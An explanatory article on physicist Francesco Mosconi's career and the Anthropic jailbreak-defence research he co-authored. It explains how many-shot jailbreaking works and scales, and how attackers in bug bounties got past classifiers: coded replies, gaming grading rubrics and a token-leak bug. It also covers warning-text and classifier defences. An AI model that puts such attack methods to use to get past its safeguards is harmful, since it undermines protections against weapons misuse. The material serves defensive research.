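# Francesco Mosconi's work on jailbreak defences and safety research at Anthropic

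## Francesco Mosconi's path from teaching deep learning to Anthropic

Francesco Mosconi is a physicist and data scientist who has worked on AI safety at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Before that, he taught data science and deep learning for most of the 2010s. He co-authored four Anthropic publications on how to keep a model from giving dangerous help, above all with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, in response to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives answers its safety training should make it refuse. All four are team papers, the largest with about forty authors, so most of the results are credited to the teams and only a small part to Mosconi by name.

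### Physics, a start-up and a training firm

Mosconi studied at the University of Padua from 1998 to 2003, with a year at Imperial College London, according to Coursalytics' directory entry *Francesco Mosconi*. He received a doctorate in 2008, but his biographies differ on which Paris institution was involved. On Udemy, Mosconi lists a joint PhD in physics and biology from Padua and the École Normale Supérieure. In a first-person biography for the training company QA, he names Padua and Université de Paris VI, as does General Assembly's *Francesco Mosconi*.

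The thesis mostly clears this up. The title page of Mosconi's *Fluctuations in biological molecules* (2008) names Padua and Université Pierre et Marie Curie, also known as Paris VI. The laboratory, though, belonged to the École Normale Supérieure, which is the address on *Torque determination on DNA with magnetic tweezers*, published by Mosconi, Allemand and colleagues in 2008.

In that paper, Mosconi and colleagues found an indirect way to measure torque, or twisting force, in a single DNA molecule. They used magnetic tweezers, which hold the molecule between a surface and a tiny magnetic bead. Magnets pull the bead with a known force and turn it a known number of times, but they don't measure the torque directly. The team measured how much the molecule shortened with each extra turn, repeated this at many pulling forces, and integrated the shortening over force to calculate the torque.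 Their figure for DNA's resistance to twisting, 94 ± 7 nanometres in the field's units, agreed with earlier estimates. Mosconi also reported that the doctorate's experiments on single enzymes had not yet given the hoped-for results.

He then left academic research, attended a summer programme at Singularity University in 2011, and worked briefly at the social media analytics firm Socialbakers and at Roche. From 2013 to 2015 he was chief data officer at Spire, which made a wearable sensor that tracks breathing and movement. Mosconi's biographies call him a co-founder, but Today's Medical Developments, in *Wearable tracks physical movement and state of mind*, names Neema Moraveji and Jonathan Palley as the founders. Spire went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in early 2015 and later turned to monitoring patients with lung disease. More than 150,000 people have worn its sensors, according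 to Y Combinator's *Spire Health*.

Mosconi also taught during this time. He was a lead instructor at General Assembly from 2014 to 2016, taught at The Data Incubator, and in 2015 started Catalit, a firm that trains and advises companies on machine learning. The main source for the following years is The Org's directory profile, *Francesco Mosconi*, which lists him as a general partner at the investment fund Pioneer Fund from 2020 and as adviser and head of analytics at the search company You.com from 2021. The profile lists his one joint doctorate as "dual PhDs", so its other details may also be inaccurate.

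### Zero to Deep Learning

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and Mosconi taught it in several formats. Catalit ran weekend workshops called Data Weekends. An online course he taught with Jose Portilla, *Deep Learning with Python and Keras*, opened on Udemy in 2017. Other formats included a five-day bootcamp called Zero to Deep Learning and a book of the same name of more than 760 pages.

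The online course was for beginning and intermediate programmers and data scientists who already knew Python, according to OpenCourser's *Deep Learning with Python and Keras*. The workshop required slightly more background. *Intro to Deep Learning with Python*, on Gary's Guide, recommended programming experience, listed some familiarity with machine learning as necessary, and described the format as half theory and half practice. One OpenCourser reviewer found the online course very basic, while another advised against it for anyone who didn't know the mathematics and statistics behind neural networks.

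Students used only free software. They built neural networks in Python with Keras and TensorFlow, and the bootcamp added Pandas, Matplotlib and Scikit-Learn for handling data, plotting it and fitting simpler models. On the bootcamp's code page, *ztdl-5-day-bootcamp*, Zero to Deep Learning argues that paying to attend is worthwhile because online courses develop practical skills only so far, and the value lies in doing the exercises with a teacher in the room.

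According to newline's chapter list, *Zero to Deep Learning* starts with handling data and ordinary machine learning, then explains what a neural network is and how it learns. It moves on to convolutional networks, which suit images, then recurrent networks for sequences, and then text. Later chapters cover training on graphics processors, improving performance, reusing models trained by others, and deploying a finished model. The online course follows nearly the same order.

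The lesson list in Careers360's *Deep Learning with Python and Keras* shows how Mosconi built up an idea in the course's section on gradient descent, the procedure by which a network learns. The section starts with derivatives and an intuition for backpropagation, then introduces the chain rule and the full calculation. After that, explanation alternates with "code along" lessons, so students hear about the learning rate and then program it, and later do the same with gradient descent. The section ends with four exercises, each with a worked solution.

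The idea is small enough to do by hand. Take a model with one adjustable number, or weight, w, that predicts y as w times x. Suppose the data hold a single point, x = 2 and y = 6, and the weight starts at 1. The prediction is 2, and the squared error is 16. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, which here comes to −16, so raising w will lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the derivative by a small fraction, the learning rate:

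new w = old w − (learning rate × derivative)

With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight w rises to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. Repeating this step brings w to 3. A deep network has many weights arranged in layers, and backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate the error's derivative for each one.

Comidoc lists 24,751 students for *Deep Learning with Python and Keras* and says the course was last updated in August 2019, before chatbots reached the public. Neither the course's lesson titles nor the book's chapter titles mention the transformer, the network design that modern language models use. Mosconi's recorded talks date from the same period and reflect similar interests. Coursalytics lists a 2013 TEDx talk on measuring happiness, a 2015 introduction to data science, and a 2019 session on TensorFlow. Mosconi appears to have given no public talk, interview or course about Claude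 or AI safety, in English or Italian, since joining Anthropic.

### The Anthropic years

No biography gives the date Mosconi joined Anthropic, and The Org lists his title, Member of Technical Staff, without a year. He was an author on Anthropic research published in April 2024, so he had probably arrived by early that year. The latest dated work with his name on it appeared in August 2025, and it is unclear whether he is still at the company at the end of 2026.

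The four publications, in order of date, are:

- *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (April 2024), on a jailbreak that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Mosconi's part concerned a defence that puts warning text around the incoming prompt.
- *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), which looked inside Claude 3 Sonnet for features, directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts.
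- *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), on separate models that flag harmful inputs and outputs.
- *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025), on taking weapons-related documents out of the text a model first learns from.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how it fails to

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses nearly all the data. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.01 if the model gave that token 99%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, as in the one-weight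 example, but with billions of weights and trillions of tokens.

To predict text well, a model has to learn much of what the text is about. Pretraining treats a page on baking and a page on nerve agents the same way, unless someone has removed the second page from the data. After pretraining, a model is also a poor assistant because it only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, as on an exam paper.

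Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The model first learns to imitate good replies. Then, in most current systems, it produces several replies to the same request, people or other models judge which are better, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some of the requests are harmful, and for those the preferred reply is a refusal. The model learns to decline such requests, including many that never appeared in training.

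But fine-tuning mostly changes what the model tends to do, and much of what it learned in pretraining stays in the weights. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training, so a jailbreak can bring the knowledge back out with a prompt that looks different enough or steers the model strongly into some other pattern. Many jailbreaks work only on certain questions or only occasionally. Defenders worry most about the universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain, because an attacker who has found one doesn't need to start over with each question.

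Companies look for these weaknesses through red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

An attack's success rate is easy to misread. When there are thousands of answers to grade, another language model often decides which ones count as harmful, and it makes mistakes. An answer can also sound compliant but be vague or wrong, so strict and lenient graders will produce different rates for the same attack. Even an accurate rate of 10% could mean either that the attack works one time in ten on any question, or that it always works on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest.

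Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. A low success rate per attempt is therefore weak protection against a patient attacker, unless the developer also notices the repeated attempts and cuts off the account. The attack success rate also means little without the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score zero and be useless.

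### Why weapons of mass harm come first

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* tested a fairly broad range of bad behaviour. The classifier and data-filtering work concentrates on CBRN weapons, and the arithmetic above partly explains why. Stopping 99 attempts in 100 is mostly adequate when the harm is an insulting reply, but not when the one attempt that succeeds could lead to a great many deaths.

Anthropic's other reason is that a chatbot might act as a patient, always-available expert for someone with basic technical training and bad intentions, helping them past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the project. It adds little to what trained specialists already know. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections once a model could significantly help someone with only basic training. In May 2025 the company applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it had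 not established that the model had reached that point. How much models help a novice, who still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, remains in dispute.

Questions about weapons are also hard to separate from legitimate ones, because toxicology, vaccine research and reactor engineering share much of their vocabulary and a good part of their science with weapons work. The people who ask about these fields are overwhelmingly students, doctors and engineers. A defence has to identify the rare dangerous request without refusing the legitimate ones.

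## Many-shot jailbreaking and the warning text Mosconi tested against it

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each example a shot. More shots generally improve performance, which makes in-context learning useful for showing a model a format or style without retraining it.

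In-context learning can also undo safety training, and many-shot jailbreaking exploits this. The attacker puts examples of compliance before the request. A handful of examples has little effect, but hundreds can outweigh the model's trained tendency to refuse.

Before 2023, few models could take in hundreds of examples. At the start of that year, the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, held about 4,000 tokens, or roughly a long essay. By April 2024, some models could handle a million tokens, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the research. Developers had lengthened the window so that people could work with whole books and codebases, but this also made models vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

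### The 2024 tests

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which Mosconi co-authored, tested five models that are now long out of date: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. The team gave all five yes-or-no questions designed to detect psychopathic traits, and about 128 shots were enough to make every model answer as a psychopath would.

The tests closest to real misuse used only Claude 2.0. They drew on about 10,000 questions that violated AI companies' usage policies, covering violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The attack failed completely with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts the team tried, about 70,000 tokens.

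A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the grader. Attacks with 128 shots succeeded 31% of the time. That is well short of "consistently", but the best earlier attack in HarmBench's own results for Claude 2.0 had succeeded 2% of the time.

### A power law, and why fine-tuning only bought time

Success rates reveal little while a model still refuses almost everything. The team therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise long before the model ever gives that answer. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, as in pretraining, and averaged it over many questions. After n shots it followed a power law:

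average of −log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

A lower value means a more vulnerable model. C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how quickly further examples reduce it, and the value never falls below K, however long the prompt.

C and α behave differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. If K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 4, the value is 4 at one shot, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. It falls to 2 at four shots and to 1, or about 37%, at 16 shots. If a developer regards 1 as the danger line, doubling C to 8 moves the crossing point from 16 shots to 64. Leaving C at 4 and cutting α to 0.1 moves it to about a million shots (4 to the tenth power).

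Anil and colleagues tracked models through both steps of ordinary fine-tuning, imitation and then reinforcement learning, which trains on preferred replies. Fine-tuning raised C, the resistance at the start, but did not lower α. The team then trained a model to give harmless replies to attack prompts of up to ten shots and tested it on prompts of up to 30, with the same result. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts didn't lower α either, even when those prompts made up half of the training mix. Anthropic said that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

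A delay is enough if the attack then needs more shots than the context window can hold. But windows were growing from thousands of tokens to millions, so a delay was unlikely to be enough. Anthropic could have shortened the window instead, but users would have lost the benefits of long inputs. The team concluded that a lasting fix would have to lower α or raise K, and none of its training runs changed either one much.

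Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples, so α was higher and the attack needed fewer shots.

### Where the curve may come from

The same kind of power law appeared on six harmless question-answering and reasoning datasets. The attack therefore probably relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, and a developer who weakened them would risk making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

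Joshua Batson, a co-author, built a toy model of how such a curve could arise. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. The toy model has a single head that combines information from every shot and passes it to the final question. A head's attention adds up to 1, and some of it goes to a marker at the start of the text. With n shots, the marker gets c/(n + c), where c is a constant, and each shot gets 1/(n + c).

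If all the shots are identical, the mixture differs from its limit with infinitely many shots only by the marker's share. That share shrinks roughly as 1/n, which gives α = 1. Real shots have differing details as well as a common lesson. Like random errors in any average, those details shrink more slowly, as 1/√n, which gives α = 1/2. The rest of the network passes small differences on roughly in proportion, so the attack's chance of success approaches its limit at the same rate.

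The team left testing this mechanism to later work. The mechanism is at best part of the explanation, because a fixed exponent of 1 or 1/2 doesn't explain why larger models have higher exponents.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues proposed a different formula. They treat the model as a Bayesian learner, which assigns a prior probability to each kind of text it might be processing and updates those probabilities with every example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety training has set the odds that the assistant in the text is compliant at one to a million, and that each shot is ten times more likely if the assistant is compliant. Six shots bring the odds to even. If training reduced the starting odds by another factor of a thousand, the attacker would need only three more shots.

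On synthetic data, this formula fitted whole curves about as well as the power law and better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues then compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Safety training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to learn from examples. The power law, a quite different formula, led to the same conclusion about what safety training had failed to change.

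### The Cautionary Warning Defense

The paper's list of contributions credits Mosconi with having "developed and evaluated the Cautionary Warning Defense". This defence adds warning text before and after the incoming prompt and does not change the model's weights.

The prompt opens with a paragraph warning the model that the coming question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. Under these instructions, the model should reflect and can refuse, but it should judge the intent carefully because the question may be harmless. After the user's question comes a one-sentence reminder to reply only if this doesn't conflict with the model's principles.

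In the version of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Anil and colleagues say the defence is closely related to the "self-reminders" that Xie and colleagues proposed for ChatGPT in 2023. Testing such a warning against prompts with up to 205 hostile examples was new.

The team put 256 harmful questions to Claude 2.0 in prompts of 8 to 205 shots. For comparison it tried In-Context Defense, an earlier method that places examples of refusals at the front of the prompt. These were 20 further harmful questions with refusals from Claude 2.0 that the team had checked by hand. On deception questions with 205 shots, the attack success rates were:

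| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| In-Context Defense | 54% |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | 2% |

Results were similar with shorter prompts. At every length, the refusal examples helped slightly, while the warning kept the attack's success rate low. The team noted that a defender could add more refusals as attacks got longer, but considered it impractical to adjust the defence to the size of each attack.

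The 2% figure is approximate. The automatic grader was right about 98% of the time on hand-labelled answers, so its mistakes alone could account for the remaining successes, or could hide a few more. The paper is also inconsistent about the questions, since its main text ties the three figures to the deception category while its appendix says the 256 questions came from all the harm categories. Neither problem comes close to explaining a drop of 59 percentage points.

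The reason the warning did so much better than the refusals is less clear. The two defences differed in position as well as content, since only the warning put text after the question, and the paper reports no separate tests of the warning's front and back parts. A later experiment suggests that position matters a great deal. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed one fixed example of a refusal at different points in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 63.5% with no defence, 58% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the very end, after the harmful question.

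So Mosconi's short closing reminder may have produced most of the defence's effect. A warning only at the start might even have made the model more vulnerable on long prompts. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports tests of safety instructions against four other jailbreaks, with the instructions placed in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. They worked well in short contexts but lost their effect as the context grew, until the model did worse than with no instructions. Interventions applied to the model's internal activity at every token remained effective. Those jailbreaks weren't many-shot attacks, so the comparison with Mosconi's test is indirect.

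The paper did not measure how the warning affects responses to ordinary prompts. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the text invites the model to refuse, and a developer would have to add it to harmless prompts too unless another method had already flagged the suspicious ones. The team left the question to future work, and Anthropic said in its announcement that it was still studying the trade-offs for its models' usefulness.

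Chen and colleagues did test whether their own method made models less useful for harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed. On one of the same tests, though, the refusal rate of a second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. These results make it plausible that a short closing text does little to reduce a model's usefulness, but they concern a different text and different models from Mosconi's.

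It is also unclear whether Claude's users ever encountered the Cautionary Warning Defense. When Anthropic announced the research, it said that some mitigations were already in place and that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better than fine-tuning. It cited the drop from 61% to 2% as an example but didn't say whether it had deployed that technique.

### The decision to publish

Anthropic published the attack and the defences together on 2 April 2024. It had already shared the details in confidence with academics and competing companies. Anil and colleagues describe a meeting where the attack was disclosed to many model providers and the findings on mitigations were also covered.

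The attack is easy to copy, and the team acknowledged that malicious users could adopt it. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing it anyway. More researchers working on the problem would fix it sooner, and the company wanted developers to get used to sharing such discoveries. The attack was also simple, and short versions had already been published, so others would probably find it soon. Finally, Anthropic did not think that the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

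The argument from simplicity is the strongest of these, because keeping an attack secret protects little when others are likely to rediscover it. The argument about catastrophic risk did not hold for long. Thirteen months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its stronger weapons protections, and publishing a similar discovery about such a model would have been harder to justify.

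### Defences since 2024

One of the paper's co-authors later challenged its most discouraging result. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks answered with proper refusals. They combined this with input sanitisation, which removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's from the user's text. This time the slope flattened, and on some datasets it disappeared. On one set of harmful questions with 48 shots, the share of acceptable answers rose from about 55% to 98%.

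Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, which included attacks in the form they take after sanitisation. Without those examples, the model's resistance didn't carry over to attacks unlike the ones in training. They also checked for side effects more thoroughly than the 2024 team did with the warning. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned from examples just as well, but automated judges preferred the original's replies in long friendly conversations.

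This probably does not overturn the 2024 finding. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the experiments used a window of only 8,192 tokens, whereas Anil and colleagues had seen α hold steady into the hundreds of shots on larger models. On one of the four datasets, the researchers project that the attack would work again at about 256 shots, four times what the window could hold. If so, the defence would again only delay the attack, though considerably.

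Letting a reasoning model think for longer before it answers can defend against many-shot attacks without any training against them. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They ran many-shot attacks on arithmetic problems, where the attacker's goal was a specified wrong answer, such as 42. More reasoning generally lowered the attacks' success rate, often to near zero. But arithmetic has clear right answers, while even people disagree about which answers to realistic misuse requests break the rules. When other attacks used such requests, extra reasoning sometimes gave no protection, because the attacker could find a phrasing that the policy didn't clearly forbid.

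Many-shot prompts had become less effective by then but still worked. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers about 10% of the time without any added defence, and between 4% and 5% of the time with the closing refusal example. On Llama 3.1 8B, the example kept working at up to 256 shots.

Anthropic's next defence was to put separate classifiers around the model, so that a jailbreak that worked on the model would still have to get past them. Long prompts may be a problem for such classifiers too. According to *LongGuard* (2026), safety classifiers and their benchmarks had dealt almost exclusively with short text.

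## How Constitutional Classifiers screen Claude's inputs and outputs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) credits Mosconi, Anjali Gopal and Logan Graham with "domain expertise around harm areas". Other members of the team generated the data, trained the classifiers and ran the tests. The paper doesn't specify which harm areas Mosconi covered or whether he wrote any of the rules.

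Constitutional Classifiers learn what to flag from synthetic examples, which another model generates from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The team calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character.

An error in the list of rules carries over into every example generated from it, so writing the rules takes someone who knows the science. A rule that is too broad blocks pharmacists and chemistry students, while one that is too narrow may omit a step that looks routine to a layperson but a specialist would recognise as the hard part of making a weapon. The same knowledge helps in choosing test questions, since the team recommends using ones that a malicious actor would need answered.

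Even with good rules, classifiers are more likely to misjudge advanced science. The paper's improved classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

### From written rules to training examples

The published constitution for chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with getting around the controls on them. A much longer list of permitted requests includes explaining common medicines and school chemistry. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Claude's own training is supposed to handle those, and the classifier has to learn not to block them.

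The permitted list improves security as well as convenience. Classifiers the team trained without the examples generated from it caught far fewer attacks. Developers set a classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks, so that it rarely blocks harmless requests. If the classifier gives many harmless requests high scores, developers have to raise the threshold, and the classifier misses more attacks.

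Sharma and colleagues generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude not trained to refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The team then made more examples through augmentation, which meant translating the originals, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Augmentation preserves the meaning, so a harmful example keeps its label.

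The team also automated part of its red teaming by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking it to generate more, including long prompts and attacks spread over several turns. Training on this material improved the first classifiers, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons version because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories and interfered with training. The team also trained both versions on a pool of ordinary harmless text.

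### Two classifiers and a score at every token

The input classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers. It is a language model that answers a templated question about whether the conversation is harmful, and its score comes from the probability it assigns to each possible answer. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with Claude, since a coded reply might get past the output classifier.

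The output classifier reads only Claude's reply. This helps against many-shot jailbreaking, because the harmful answer still has to appear in the reply, however long the prompt is. Users expect to see text as the model writes it, so the classifier checks the reply as it streams, although waiting for the complete reply would be simpler. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes the threshold.

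Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the first three tokens score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The system stops at the third token. A fourth token might have scored a reassuring 0.2, but the user never sees it. What counts is the highest score so far, or running maximum:

| Token | Score | Running maximum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Stop |

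Sharma and colleagues used this rule in training. If the reply in the example was harmless, the classifier's error at the fourth token would be −ln(1 − 0.8), or 1.61, using the running maximum, compared with −ln(1 − 0.2), or 0.22, using that token's own score. The false alarm at token three keeps adding to the error for the rest of the reply, so the classifier learns to give a high score only when it is confident.

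Training on the running maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team therefore started with each token's own score and gradually shifted the weight to the running maximum, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

A streaming classifier can also react too late. To check for this, the team cut 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. In about 1.2% of cases, the text a user would already have seen was harmful.

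### The prototype's bug bounty

The first evaluation tested a prototype against human attackers. The team invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. From usage logs, the team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is based on the low, cautious end of that range.

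None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of the helpful-only model's. Nine reports answered more than six by that standard. When the team required detail similar to that model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

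To measure how much each part of the system contributed, the team replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. The attack success rate was about 14% for Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many participants had altered their questions so much to get past the defences that the answers were no longer useful.

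But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing so much made it impractical as a product, and also made it much easier for it to block attacks.

### The improved system

The second evaluation used new classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They covered only chemical weapons. The attacks were computer-generated and included combinations and disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, puts the lower figure at 4.4%. The 86% figure is high partly because the team had first discarded attacks that failed on a helpful-only model.

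The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was too small to be statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computing power required by an estimated 23.7%.

People who ask about chemistry would notice the extra refusals more. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. When the team applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules of the bug bounty, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the better-known figure.

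The two evaluations can't be combined into one result, because skilled people attacked a system that refused far too much, while the practical system was tested on a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to it.

### Grading answers and estimating the danger

Both evaluations used rubrics, lists of the details that a full answer should contain. The team collected answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model extract the recurring details. Another model then counted how many of them appeared in an attacker's answer. In the bug bounty, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

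A rubric of this kind measures how closely an answer resembles the helpful-only model's answer, which is not quite the same as measuring whether it would work. Participants noticed they could score points with very long answers, or by asking a harmless-sounding version of the question whose answer shared some of the details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. That may be right, but it is also convenient for them, and they concede that the rubrics sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from usable instructions and could score answers too high or too low. Attackers also had no financial reason to continue once they had reached half the detail, so their scores may understate what they could have extracted.

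In an appendix, the team uses a simplified model to estimate what partial answers would be worth to someone building a weapon. The project has N steps, and all must succeed. With fully detailed advice, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With half the detail, it succeeds 50% of the time. Based on the bug bounty's best participant, the team assumes that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of success per step is then:

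0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a ten-step project, the chance of completing every step drops from about 60% to 7%. For 50 steps, it drops from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, a factor of roughly 36,000. The paper reports a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000 in the 50-step case.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. With two independent attempts per step, the chance of success at each step would be 99.75% without the classifiers and about 94.7% with them, and the classifiers would reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 13. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking again, and they present the model as an illustration. It does support the weaker conclusion that unreliable help loses more of its value the longer the project is.

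### The public demonstration and Claude Opus 4

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, and 339 people passed the first level. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

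Breaking the system took skill and time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. The successful answers had lower rubric scores than a helpful-only model's on seven of the eight questions, although participants generally moved on as soon as they passed. In some ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

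In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4. They included Constitutional Classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution now divided uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and potentially legitimate but also relevant to weapons. Anthropic had consulted outside biosecurity specialists about the threats. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

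Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get past the classifiers. It uses slower, more accurate models to search past traffic for them, pays for reports of new ones through a permanent bug bounty, and aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. The safeguards report says protection is weaker against threats that require only a small amount of advice. It also says the deployed classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the demonstration because they were smaller and had to refuse less often.

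### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the next version in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Mosconi is not an author and does not appear in the contributions or acknowledgements.

A classifier that sees only the reply can miss harm that is apparent only when the reply is read with the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found it harder to beat, but it used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

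The team then reduced the computation required by using two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which uses the long list of numbers Claude already computes for every token as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes almost no extra computation and needs no separate language model. The probe averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

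Training a probe to score a stream token by token is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the estimated probability of harm for that shared beginning towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by the probe's current harm score for that token. For example, if three tokens scored −2, 0 and 3, where higher means more harmful, the team's settings would give them about 1%, 5% and 95% of the weight. Training then penalises the probe only slightly for scoring the beginning as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

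When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores almost equally. Each catches some attacks that the other misses. The paper compares the four designs, with computing cost relative to the earlier pair of classifiers:

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
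|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

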